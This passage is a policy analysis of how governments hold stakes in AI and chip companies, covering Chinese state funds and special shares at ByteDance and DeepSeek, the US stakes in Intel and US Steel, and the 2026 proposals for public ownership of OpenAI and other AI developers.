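A court may never decide the matter. In October 2026 J. Benjamin Greenberg, a shareholder in the rival stablecoin company Circle, sued Trump and World Liberty under the constitutional clause that bars presidents from taking payments from foreign governments without Congress's consent. As NDTV's *Trump's Crypto Firm Sued Over Alleged Profits From $2 Billion UAE-Linked Deal* notes, similar suits during Trump's first term recovered no money and did not force him to change his business practices. Greenberg must first show that he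 has the right to sue on Circle's behalf. He may also have to show that a vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon was paying on behalf of the Emirati state. That is hard to prove or disprove because Tahnoon is a senior official, the chair of state funds and a private investor. In late November, IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reported that a Democratic lawmaker was questioning the timing of the first deal.

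American bank regulators have tried to limit some investors' influence over World Liberty. In August 2026 they gave preliminary approval for it to set up a bank. Ledger Insights' *OCC grants World Liberty Trust a preliminary trust charter, with notable smallprint* reports that three indirect investors signed promises not to seek board seats or influence management, and that Trump's son Eric signed one of them. Because the promises restrict control rights but not cash-flow rights, they may keep politics out of the bank's management but don't address the President's conflict of interest, which comes from the profits. If G42 applies to keep its access to chips in April 2027, his Commerce Secretary will decide.

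## China: state funds, special shares and Party committees in AI companies

Most of China's leading AI developers are private companies run by founders or professional managers, so officials there rarely hold a position like Sheikh Tahnoon's at G42. The state influences these companies through government investment funds, which buy minority stakes, and through special management shares held by state bodies. These shares, China's version of the golden share, usually amount to about 1 percent of a subsidiary and come with a board seat. The state also has influence through Communist Party committees, which exist inside both private and state-owned companies.

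### How government funds choose AI companies

A Chinese government fund is usually a limited partnership, in which one partner makes the decisions and the others mainly supply money. A government agency is the deciding partner and can veto investments. The money comes from taxes and land sales, and from state-owned companies and banks that join as the other partners. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) identified 1,863 of these funds, with total capital of $912 billion by mid-2023.

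Nearly three-quarters of the money passed through other funds before it reached a business, so the economists traced shareholders through up to four layers. Each layer puts another manager between the officials and the company. A city that owns 10 percent of a fund that owns 10 percent of a developer has a claim on 1 percent of the developer's profits and probably no contact with its board.

The funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Few of these companies train large models. The economists classed a company as AI if its registered business description contained terms such as "machine learning", "big data" or "automation", and 1.4 million Chinese companies met this test. Their results therefore apply better to ordinary software businesses than to frontier developers.

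The economists compared how much software was produced by companies that government funds backed and companies that private venture capital funds backed. At the time of investment, the privately backed companies had produced about three times as much. Afterwards, the government-backed companies grew faster, increasing their output by around 500 percent by the end of 2023, but the privately backed companies still produced more in total.

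A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. A government-backed company that grows by 500 percent from 4 programs ends up with 24, while a privately backed company that grows by 300 percent from 12 ends up with 48. Fast percentage growth is easier from a low starting point, so it is weak evidence that officials choose better than private investors. Having the government as a shareholder may also help a company win government contracts, which would increase its output whatever its quality. Still, the government-backed companies clearly outperformed companies that received no investment at all. The economists point out that this is hard to explain if the funds mainly waste money or give it to friends.

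Of the 4,115 AI companies that received both government and private money, about 71 percent got the government's first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the company directly rather than through another fund, and this difference was larger for companies with little software to show. Investors may have concluded that officials knew something about the company or about future policy. The economists acknowledge that investors may instead have wanted a share in the company's government connections, including corrupt ones. The order of the investments can't show which explanation is right.

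The study also can't show how the funds behave as shareholders. Its data cover who invested, when, and what software the companies produced, but not who sat on their boards or whether a fund ever overruled a manager.

### Local growth, corruption and the 2025 rules

Many government funds have instructions to invest locally. Private funds cluster in China's rich coastal provinces, while government funds are spread more evenly and invest in poorer provinces with few private investors. Beraja and colleagues also found that companies with investors from their own region later produced more software than those with investors from elsewhere, whether the investors were public or private. This may be because investors know more about nearby businesses. But local investment also suits officials who want to boost growth in their own area or, in some cases, enrich themselves.

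Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops large language models, has attracted money from more than one city. In March 2025 it announced raising over 1 billion yuan ($137 million) from investors including a fund backed by the city of Hangzhou. According to HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*, Zhipu said it would focus on serving businesses in the surrounding province and the wider Yangtze delta. Three months earlier it had raised 3 billion yuan from a group that included Zhongguancun Science City, a state-backed investor from Beijing. Hangzhou wants to become a centre for AI, and it seems to have invested more for that reason than to influence how Zhipu builds its models.

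Officials with discretion over which companies to fund can take bribes for their decisions. In 2022 the Party's anti-corruption agency announced an investigation of Ding Wenwu, who ran the national semiconductor fund. In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued new guidelines for government funds. It barred officials from setting up funds to attract businesses to their area, encouraged them to reduce or drop quotas for local investment, and advised against judging a fund by the losses of a single project or year.

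Dropping the quotas should do little harm to the funds' results, because a fund can still choose a nearby company it knows well. Companies in poor provinces may lose more, since they have few private investors to turn to. The advice on losses is sensible for risky investments, most of which fail, but it could also help a corrupt official pass off a favour as an unlucky investment.

### DeepSeek: state money mostly without votes

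DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose cheap and powerful models surprised American competitors in early 2025, took no outside investment until 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, then raised money in two rounds on terms that left him in control.

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Part from state-linked investors | 2 percent | 27 percent |
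| Votes for outside investors | None, except for the national AI fund | Mostly none, except for the national AI fund |

Most investors in the first round had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, which owns the shares, and keep their stakes for five years. The exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the government set up in early 2025. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that the fund invested about $150 million directly in DeepSeek, much less than it first planned, and that it had at one point hoped to lead the round. The fund kept its voting rights and can sell at any time, according to a report by The Information cited in The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. Reuters could not immediately confirm these terms.

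At a valuation of $50 billion, $150 million buys 0.3 percent of the company, which is too small a stake to decide anything through ordinary votes. The stake would matter if it came with a veto, a board seat or a right to internal documents, but the reports mention none of these.

State-linked investors put in far more during the second round. They contributed 27 percent of the money, including 8 billion yuan each from the state telephone company China Mobile and the brokerage CITIC Securities, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek第2輪千億融資 騰訊寧王領跑 引30家投資人入場*. At DeepSeek's new valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, the state-linked investors' combined contribution would be worth about 4.6 percent of the company. Liang still controls the partnership, and some state investors stayed out because they would not accept this structure, as World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports.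 Investors also received little information about the company and had almost no room to negotiate.

Those who invested in DeepSeek have cash-flow rights but almost no control rights, the reverse of a golden share. But DeepSeek was already useful to the government before the national fund owned any of it. Mint reports that in the year before the first round, DeepSeek helped Huawei and other Chinese chip companies adapt their products to run powerful AI models, which supports the government's aim of relying less on foreign technology. DeepSeek had its own reasons to help, because American export controls limit its access to the best chips.

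### The 1 percent share in ByteDance's subsidiary

Special management shares began as a way to control news. In 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, ordered all online news providers to adopt them, according to Sayari's *China’s Use of Golden Shares*. The best-documented example is at ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin and invests heavily in AI.

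ByteDance's parent company is in the Cayman Islands, and global investors held about 60 percent of it in 2021. The state's share is in a mainland subsidiary, Beijing ByteDance Technology, which became Beijing Douyin Information Service in 2022. Yang and Goh (2021) report that the subsidiary holds some of the licences for Douyin and the news app Toutiao. Because the state's share is in the subsidiary, TikTok's chief executive could tell the American Congress that the Party had no votes in ByteDance. Business Insider India responded that the details were more complicated.

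The 1 percent stake belongs to an investment company called WangTouZhongWen, which registered it in April 2021. The company's three owners are a fund controlled by the CAC, the national broadcaster and the investment arm of Beijing's city government, according to BusinessLive's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance* (2021). They paid 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. At that price the whole subsidiary would be worth about $31 million, while in March 2023 investors valued the ByteDance group at about $220 billion. Much of the group's value may lie outside the subsidiary, but the low price suggests that the state was buying influence and had little interest in dividends.

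The state appoints one of the subsidiary's three directors. It chose Wu Shugang, who had supervised online commentary for the CAC. The list of powers below draws on GW Law and a *Financial Times* report cited in The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans*.

| Matter | Reported power |
|---|---|
| Business strategy and investment plans | The state's director has a say |
| Mergers, acquisitions and the use of profits | The state's director has a say |
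| The top three executives and their pay | The state's director has a vote |
| Content safety | The state's director may chair a committee |
| Appointing or dismissing Douyin's editor-in-chief | The state shareholder has a veto |

The other two directors could outvote Wu on most of these matters. But he has a stronger position than COMSAT's presidential directors, because he has a specific task, a committee to carry it out and a regulator to report to, and his shareholder has a veto. ByteDance's "content safety" committee seems to be concerned with what users may see and say, since Wu's background is in supervising commentary. The arrangement suggests that a government can give a public director real power, though here the purpose appears to be censorship.

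It is unclear how much Wu uses this power. According to reports cited by The China Project, he rarely attends meetings, and ByteDance usually deals with the CAC directly. The CAC regulates the company and owns part of it through its fund, a combination the OECD warns against. The CAC's regulatory powers probably matter more to ByteDance than one vote on a subsidiary's board.

In 2018, three years before WangTouZhongWen registered its stake, the media regulator shut down Neihan Duanzi, a ByteDance joke app, for "vulgar" content (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Open Forum's *Tyranny, Tik-Tok and you* adds that the authorities made ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publish an apology for failing to respect the Party's "socialist core values".

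The share may still give officials access that regulation doesn't. Meg Rithmire, a political economist at Harvard Business School, told The China Project that the government sometimes wants insight into a company and access to it, which "means a seat at the table" but not necessarily control. A director can learn about a new product before its release, when the company can still change it easily, whereas a regulator without a seat may not hear of it until millions of people are using it.

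Other media platforms have accepted similar terms. A state-owned company holds 1 percent of a subsidiary of Weibo, a social network, and can appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto certain decisions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Securing Shares and Appointing Directors"... China Directly Intervenes in Internet Companies' Management*. Oster and Osawa describe the ByteDance share as part of a wider effort to oversee social media and news. Officials could want special shares in chatbot developers for the same reason, since chatbots also answer questions about politics.

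### What is known about Party committees

The Party's constitution calls for a branch in any workplace with at least three Party members, and Chinese company law requires companies to make the branch's activities possible. ByteDance has had a Party branch since 2014 and later set up a Party committee, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *TikTok*. The committee's secretary, Zhang Fuping, was also ByteDance's editor-in-chief, and Sayari (2026) notes that Wu joined him on the subsidiary's board. Zhang and Wu, a former official of the internet regulator, therefore held two of the three seats, which gave them a majority if they voted together. But Zhang was also a ByteDance executive, and may have represented the company to the Party as often as he represented the Party to the company.

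In 2020 a TikTok manager told Australian legislators that 130 of ByteDance's senior managers were Party members, according to BusinessLive's *TikTok allays fears in Australia over links to communist party* (2020). He said this did not affect the security of Australian users' data. The number is weak evidence either way, because the Party has about 100 million members and many people join to help their careers.

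Outside critics make stronger claims. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, writes that the Party committee "micromanages" ByteDance's decisions. *TikTok, ByteDance, and their ties to the Chinese Communist Party*, a submission to the Australian Senate by Lee, Luttrell and colleagues (2023), concludes that ByteDance is no longer truly a private enterprise. It draws partly on since-deleted web pages about Party activities, and the deletions suggest that the company or the authorities preferred not to publicise those activities. But outsiders can find out that a committee exists and what it announces much more easily than what it decides. According to Rithmire, "we don't know how these Party cells influence firms' decisions".

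The Party's power is easier to see in state-owned companies, because it appoints their leaders. The Party's Organization Department chooses and evaluates the top executives at about fifty of the largest, according to *Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2015). The Party and the government's shareholding agency also move executives between competing companies, as they did in the telephone industry in 2004 and 2007. The OECD wants boards to appoint and remove chief executives, but a manager whom the Party may move to a competitor in a few years has good reason to put the Party's wishes ahead of the board's.

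### Does ownership predict influence?

Milhaupt and Zheng, two American law professors, argue that ownership is a poor guide to a Chinese company's relationship with the state. In their view, the state has less control over the companies it owns than its shares suggest, and more control over private ones.

The telecommunications company ZTE illustrates the first half of this argument. State-owned entities held 51 percent of ZTE's largest shareholder, a holding company with a 30.76 percent stake, which gave the state a claim on about 16 percent of ZTE's profits. But under a 1993 agreement, the state shareholders left management of the business to the holding company's private minority shareholders in exchange for a guaranteed minimum return. At ByteDance, by contrast, the state holds 1 percent of a subsidiary and can veto the choice of an editor.

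Milhaupt and Zheng also point out that until 2007 the companies under central government ownership paid the state little or nothing in dividends. They then had to pay up to 10 percent of their profits, and from 2011 between 5 and 15 percent, compared with an average of 33 percent at state-owned companies in five developed economies. The Chinese public was therefore receiving few of the financial benefits of ownership, which Furendal's argument from justice depends on. State-owned companies also sometimes refuse to carry out government policies, most notably in real estate, according to Borkson's summary of Milhaupt's argument.

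Private companies seek out officials for subsidies, licences and protection from competitors. Milhaupt and Zheng call this capture of the state, which they define broadly to include both bribery and alliances in which a company prospers by serving the government's goals. A large company that keeps its distance from officials risks losing these advantages. If they are right, selling part of a state company to private investors won't free it from politics. MacroPolo's *Why Mixed-Ownership Reforms Cannot Fix China's State Sector* reports that Milhaupt and Zheng drew this conclusion about China's reforms.

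They concede that their evidence on state companies is circumstantial and that ownership is not completely irrelevant. They suggest that the Party moves executives around because it lacks better means of controlling them, but these moves can also be read as a sign of control, since the Party has no such power over Liang at DeepSeek. Their article appeared in 2015, before the state took a special share in ByteDance and invested in DeepSeek.

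The behavior of investors and founders in China suggests that shares bring influence over a company. Liang went to great trouble to keep votes away from his investors, and some state investors refused to invest without voting rights. Beraja and colleagues cite a field experiment in China by Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2024) as evidence that government investors may interfere in companies' decisions. The studies of Chinese companies described earlier also found differences linked to state ownership, although none was about AI.

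These findings are compatible with Milhaupt and Zheng's argument if ownership and political power affect different decisions. A state shareholder may influence where a company opens an office, whom it hires or how much it spends on research. The Party can make any company in China comply on matters it considers important, such as what people can read. Comparing companies by ownership would miss this political influence, because it applies to all of them.

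### Facial recognition and the state as customer

The state can also shape what a company builds by buying its products. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined data on 9,267 episodes of political unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog. It found that local governments bought more facial recognition software after unrest in their area, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

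The companies that won the contracts then innovated more, for commercial customers as well as for the government. The economists conclude that the technology strengthens the regime and that the regime's spending encourages further innovation. Local authorities bought cameras along with the software and may have changed their policing at the same time, so the size of the software's own effect is harder to establish than the general pattern.

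This evidence is about the state as a customer, so it cannot show whether companies with state shareholders were more willing to supply the police, or whether any director objected. But it does affect how to read the growth figures for the companies the government funds invested in, because producing more software is a poor measure of public benefit if some of it helps officials suppress protest. A fund could choose promising companies, earn a good return and attract private money while the public became less able to complain.

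None of the powers reported at ByteDance, DeepSeek or Zhipu is specifically about testing AI models for dangerous capabilities or delaying their release. Hangzhou's investment was meant to help the city's economy, the national fund is part of China's industrial policy, and the special shares at ByteDance and Weibo help officials control what people read. A director with Wu's powers could in principle also insist on safety tests, but he would do so only if the officials who appointed him wanted it, and Chinese citizens cannot vote out officials who don't.

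## Intel: the United States as a passive shareholder

Intel designs processors and is one of the few companies able to manufacture advanced chips in the United States. In August 2025 it agreed to give the American government a stake of nearly 10 percent in exchange for grants the company had already won, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law meant to bring chipmaking back to America. The stake came without a board seat or a veto, both of which the Chinese state received with its 1 percent share in ByteDance's subsidiary.

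Intel missed the market for phone chips, then fell further behind in AI and lost nearly $19 billion in 2024, according to *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (Price, Liedtke and Buckley, 2025). The Biden administration had awarded Intel up to about $7.8 billion for factories and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence and intelligence agencies. The company had received only $2.2 billion when the Trump administration put the rest on hold.

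### What the agreement gives and withholds

Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, the government would pay out $8.87 billion and receive up to 433.3 million shares, which works out at $20.47 each. The maximum was equal to 9.9 percent of Intel's shares before the deal. Intel had 5,026 million shares by April 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), so the full holding came to about 8.6 percent.

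| Term | What the public gets | What the public does not get |
|---|---|---|
| 433.3 million shares | A claim on Intel's value and any dividends | Freedom to sell: no sales for a year, then only through broad offerings to many investors |
| No board seat | Some distance from Intel's mistakes | A say in its decisions |
| No information rights | The reports that every shareholder receives | Internal documents |
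| A promise to vote with the board | A free vote if the deal or Intel's relationship with the government is at risk | A vote against directors or plans it dislikes |
| A warrant for 240.5 million more shares at $20 | Cheap shares if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business by August 2030 | A veto over that sale |

The government's Intel shares carry votes, but it must normally cast them as Intel's board recommends. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said the shares would be non-voting. If every share were voted, opponents would need about 55 percent of the votes not held by the government to defeat a board proposal. *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), a lawsuit by an Intel shareholder, objects that the directors gained a benefit no other shareholder received. Unlike the Norwegian state at Telenor, the Commerce Department cannot normally threaten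 to vote against a chair it no longer trusts.

The warrant is the closest thing the government has to a control right. The government wants Intel to keep its foundry business, which makes chips for outside customers, and could exercise the warrant if Intel sold the business. At a share price of $57.40, exercising the whole warrant would gain the government $9 billion at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. This should discourage a sale, but it also means the treasury would profit if Intel sold anyway.

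A less conspicuous term creates a similar conflict. Intel placed 158.7 million of the shares in escrow, and the government receives one for every $20 it pays Intel under the Secure Enclave program. If the government doesn't pay the full amount, for whatever reason, it gets half of the remaining shares for free and Intel cancels the rest. At a share price of *P*, paying for a share gains the government *P* − 20, while not paying gains it *P*/2. A government that cared only about money would therefore prefer not to pay if the price were below $40, as it was on the day of the deal. The price has since risen well above $40, and the government presumably wants the chips, but its interest as a shareholder could have conflicted with its interest as a customer.

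The government also gave up existing control when the Commerce Department released Intel from most of the conditions on its factory grants at the closing on 27 August. A second filing, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for that date, lists the dropped conditions as project milestones, workforce requirements that went beyond the law, and a duty to share cash flow above certain thresholds. Intel still may not spend the grant money on dividends or share buybacks, and it still faces limits on expanding in certain foreign countries. In Hart and colleagues' model, the government gave up much of a contract without gaining the right to decide matters the contract had left open.

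### What the stake is worth

President Trump boasted that he had paid "zero" for Intel, which was right in that the government had already committed the money. But much of it still depended on milestones, since by June 2025 Intel had claimed only $850 million that it had earned but not yet received. The deal waived the milestones and brought forward the remaining $5.7 billion in factory grants. If the grants count as payment, the government bought its shares at about 17 percent below the market price, because Intel closed at $24.80 on the day of the deal, according to CRN's *Intel’s US Equity Deal*.

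| Date | Share price | Value of 433.3 million shares | Gain over $8.87 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | $24.80 | $10.7 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 22 June 2026, the record close | About $141 | About $61 billion | About $52 billion |
| 30 October 2026 | $65.76 | $28.5 billion | $19.6 billion |
| 27 November 2026 | $57.40 | $24.9 billion | $16.0 billion |

The June value comes from Phillips (2026), *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*. The shares fell almost 29 percent on 30 October alone, after Intel forecast weak sales (The Vanguard USA, *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion*). The November price comes from TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026).

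These totals include shares the government does not yet own outright. Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* reports that Intel had released only about 24 million shares from escrow in the nine months to late September 2026. On that figure, the government owned about 299 million shares. It had paid $6.2 billion for them, and they were worth $17.1 billion in late November. Its gain so far was about $11 billion, and the other $5 billion depended on further Secure Enclave payments.

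Even $11 billion is a large return on money that would otherwise have bought no shares. Part of it came from Intel's other shareholders, because the discounted shares diluted their holdings, but they have also gained from the recovery since. The government has not yet sold its shares, and such stakes can lose money. It put nearly $50 billion into General Motors during the financial crisis and lost about $10 billion when it sold its shares.

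### Pressure before the deal and customers after it

Intel described the government's investment as "passive ownership". Two weeks before the agreement, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. Tan met him at the White House four days after that demand. Trump later said that Tan came in "wanting to keep his job and he ended up giving us $10 billion".

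According to court papers described by TechSpot, David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, then offered to release the grants in return for about a tenth of Intel's stock. He said the board could refuse, but that a refusal "will have consequences" he could not predict. He also encouraged the directors to consider the value of having a friend in the administration, including when dealing with customers. The board found the terms unattractive but approved them within days. Intel's lawyers say the company negotiated and won improvements, including immediate release of the factory grants.

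MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Trump and Lutnick urged Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to use Intel's factories. Cook was in Washington in August 2025 to argue against a 100 percent tariff on imported chips, and Apple obtained an exemption. *Apple to work with Intel on US chip design and production* (Mion, 2026) reports that Trump announced in June 2026 that Apple would work with Intel. Nvidia and SpaceX also signed deals with Intel, reportedly under similar pressure.

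Apple may have had good commercial reasons too. Hess (2026), in *Trump admin reportedly urged Apple to procure chips from Intel*, notes that Apple could benefit from more suppliers, and it still expects to get most of its chips from Taiwan's TSMC. But Intel's foundry business had lost $10.4 billion over four quarters, and outside customers doubted that it could reliably make chips in large volumes. A company that did not need a favour from the President might have waited until Intel had shown that it could.

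The government also learns a lot for a shareholder without information rights. According to 龙's *强力施压苹果、英伟达，为了扶持英特尔，白宫“手段尽出”*, another summary of the *Journal*'s report, Tan visits Washington about once a month to meet Commerce officials and updates Lutnick by phone on customers. Intel's finance chief briefs a department official every quarter, and the department is pushing Intel to expand a plant in New Mexico. Intel's managers volunteer information because the company needs help that only the administration can give. By contrast, the British government had a representative on the Post Office's board and still missed the most important documents.

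The government is therefore more involved with Intel than its contractual status as a passive shareholder suggests. It is harder to say how much of its influence comes from owning shares. The administration wants more chips made in America whoever owns Intel, and it apparently began pressing Apple before it owned any Intel shares. It can also influence chip companies without a deal like Intel's. Kasanmascheff reports that when Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026, the company said input from senior officials had reassured its board about national security.

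The shares give the government a financial reason to favour Intel. At the November price, a 10 percent rise in Intel's shares would add about $2.5 billion to the value of the full stake. The shares rose more than 9 percent on the morning of the Apple announcement, according to HotHardware's *Trump Claims Apple And Intel Struck A Major US Chip Manufacturing Deal*. Trump has credited the government's investment with Intel's recovery, so he also has a political reason to want a high share price. TSMC is also building factories in America, where it has to compete with Intel while Intel's largest shareholder, the government, sets the tariffs.

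There is a public-interest case for steering customers to Intel. Depending on factories in Taiwan creates a risk for the whole United States, but each chip buyer considers only its own share of that risk. Intel's executives have said that they would have had to cut investment sharply without money from the government, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The same case would justify a subsidy or tariff that benefits any company manufacturing in America, which would support domestic production without giving the government a reason to favor one producer.

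### The golden share in US Steel

In June 2025, two months before the Intel deal, the Trump administration took the opposite kind of stake in US Steel, one with veto powers but no claim on profits. It allowed the Japanese company Nippon Steel to buy US Steel on condition that the government received a single golden share. The share lets the President appoint a director and block US Steel from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, changing its name, sending production or jobs abroad, or closing certain plants early.

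In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after Lutnick reportedly warned that the President would use his golden share to veto it. This helped the plant's workers, but Nippon Steel has to pay to run any plant that the President stops it from closing. A golden share therefore lets a President please voters at no cost to the budget. At Intel, by contrast, the government owns part of the company, so it would bear part of the loss if it pushed Intel into a bad decision.

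The US government's stakes in US Steel and Intel give ordinary citizens little say, because the President holds the vetoes at US Steel and the Commerce Department has pledged to vote with Intel's board.

### The challenge in court

The legal basis of the Intel stake is less clear than that of the golden share, which grew out of the President's legal power to block foreign takeovers. The Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued the company's directors and the Commerce Department in March 2026, arguing that neither the CHIPS Act nor any other law lets the government acquire shares in this way. He also alleges that Trump's threats coerced the board, and that the board's law firm had a conflict of interest because it had promised $100 million of free legal work for causes the government backed. He wants the court to cancel the shares, which would eliminate the taxpayers' gain.

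Like Paisner, several lawyers and bankers questioned the deal's legality when Intel announced it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Intel warns of potential business risks related to US government’s investment* (2025), and Intel warned investors that a court or Congress could find the transaction void. The Justice Department maintains that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the deal. The Commerce Department moved Paisner's case to federal court in April, as Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports, and Intel has asked for its dismissal. Paisner was still pursuing the case at the end of November.

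### Forty-one companies and a defence bill

The Intel deal is the best known of many. In November 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation that opposes such deals, counted 41 companies in which the administration had acquired or sought a stake. Of these deals, 15 had closed in full, four had closed in part, and 22 had only been announced. Cato's count excludes stakes in single projects and investments by a development finance agency that has had its own authority to buy shares since 2018. In July, Fortune counted 30 "equity or quasi-equity" deals totalling about $26.7 billion. If that total includes the whole Intel agreement, Intel accounts for a third of it.

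Congress may authorise some of these investments explicitly. Section 1051 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would let the Pentagon buy stakes in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries until 2037. It would not cover chipmakers or AI developers. Reason's *Trump Has Used Taxpayer Money To Purchase Stakes in Dozens of Companies* (2026) reports that the bill would cap investments at $500 million and ownership at 50 percent. The Senate committee also wants an oversight board and regular briefings, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026).

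The committee acknowledges in its own report a "high possibility for distorting markets or corruption" when officials handle such investments. Yet it reportedly rejected an amendment that would have banned stakes in companies with ties to the president, his family or his cabinet. The Pentagon's $620 million loan to Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker with links to Donald Trump Jr., had already raised the question of such ties. Section 1053 of the bill, which even Cato wants to keep, would require the Pentagon to show the defence committees the unredacted terms of its past loans and investments within 30 days.

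Douglas Holtz-Eakin, the former Congressional Budget Office director who had warned about Fannie Mae's implicit guarantee, asked who gets the contract if the Pentagon owns shares in one supplier and a competitor offers a better price. A stake in OpenAI would raise the same question whenever an agency bought AI services. Holtz-Eakin recommends long-term purchase contracts instead of shareholdings. A guaranteed price can keep a mine open without giving the Pentagon a reason to want the mine's competitors to fail. But if the mine became very profitable, its private owners would keep the profit, while taxpayers, who had carried much of the risk, would get only the minerals.

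The provision is not yet law. The House passed its own version of the defence bill by 216 to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*, and the two chambers must still agree on a common text. In November, Holtz-Eakin and a coalition of advocacy groups from left and right urged both armed services committees to drop section 1051. If Congress does not finish by early January, the bill lapses, and the Democrats who then take over both chambers will have to decide whether to revive it. Dropping the section would not undo the existing deals, which the administration made without it.

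## Two American proposals: 5 percent of OpenAI, or half of each large AI company

Two proposals from 2026 would make the American public part-owner of companies that train AI models, which neither the Intel deal nor the Senate's defence bill would do. OpenAI discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares, under a plan in which its rivals would do the same. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill to take half of every large AI company, along with voting rights and board seats.

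In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a *New York Times* essay, Sanders argues that AI companies built their models on humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. His reasoning resembles Furendal's argument from justice. Sanders also wants the public to help decide what the companies do, a role that OpenAI's plan does not appear to offer.

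### OpenAI's 5 percent

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would hold assets tied to the growth of AI companies and pass the gains to citizens, including those who own no investments. In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested to the Trump administration that the government take 5 percent of the company. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta might give up stakes of the same size, though it was unclear whether they would agree. According to Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*, the administration and Anthropic had not discussed a stake, and any deal would probably need an act of Congress. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes a donation of 1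 to 5 percent that would use no taxpayer money.

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so a 5 percent stake was worth $42.6 billion. That is about $125 for each of the roughly 342 million people in the United States. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value every year, each person would receive about $6. Stakes in other developers would add to this, but paying each person $100 a year at the same rate would take 5 percent stakes in companies worth a combined total of nearly $14 trillion.

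Altman reportedly argued that a public stake was the best way to share the gains from AI. Companies may also have self-interested reasons to offer one. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) calls a small public stake potential "political insurance", because it could cost a developer less than harsh regulation, an antitrust case or a forced break-up. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may also want protection from Chinese competition and from their own difficulty making a profit.

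Altman first raised the idea with the administration in early 2025, so the government's later restrictions on the release of several models cannot have prompted it. The offer looks like an attempt to win goodwill because the report appeared just after those restrictions.

### What the Sanders bill would take

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics or large AI models. A model counts as large if its training used at least 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust each year as training methods improve.

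A company that also does other business would have 90 days to split off its AI operations, and the government would take half of the AI part only. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) warns that the government would get half of everything from Amazon to Nvidia, but it overlooks this limit for a company such as Amazon. Axios is more convincing when it asks how a large technology company could tell its AI business from the rest. A search engine that answers questions with a language model arguably belongs to both. The two businesses could not share directors or run joint ventures after the split, and 90 days is very little time to separate them.

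The company would pay the tax in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a firm with 100 shares would have to create 100 more and give them all to the Treasury, which would then hold half. If the firm later issued 10 shares to its employees, it would owe the fund another 10. The fund would also receive half of each class of shares, so a founder could not keep control through shares with extra votes. A founder who held 60 percent of the votes would be left with 30 percent. Companies that underpaid would face a penalty clause, apparently meant to raise the fund's holding to 60 percent. The firm with 100 shares would then have to issue 150 new shares instead of 100.

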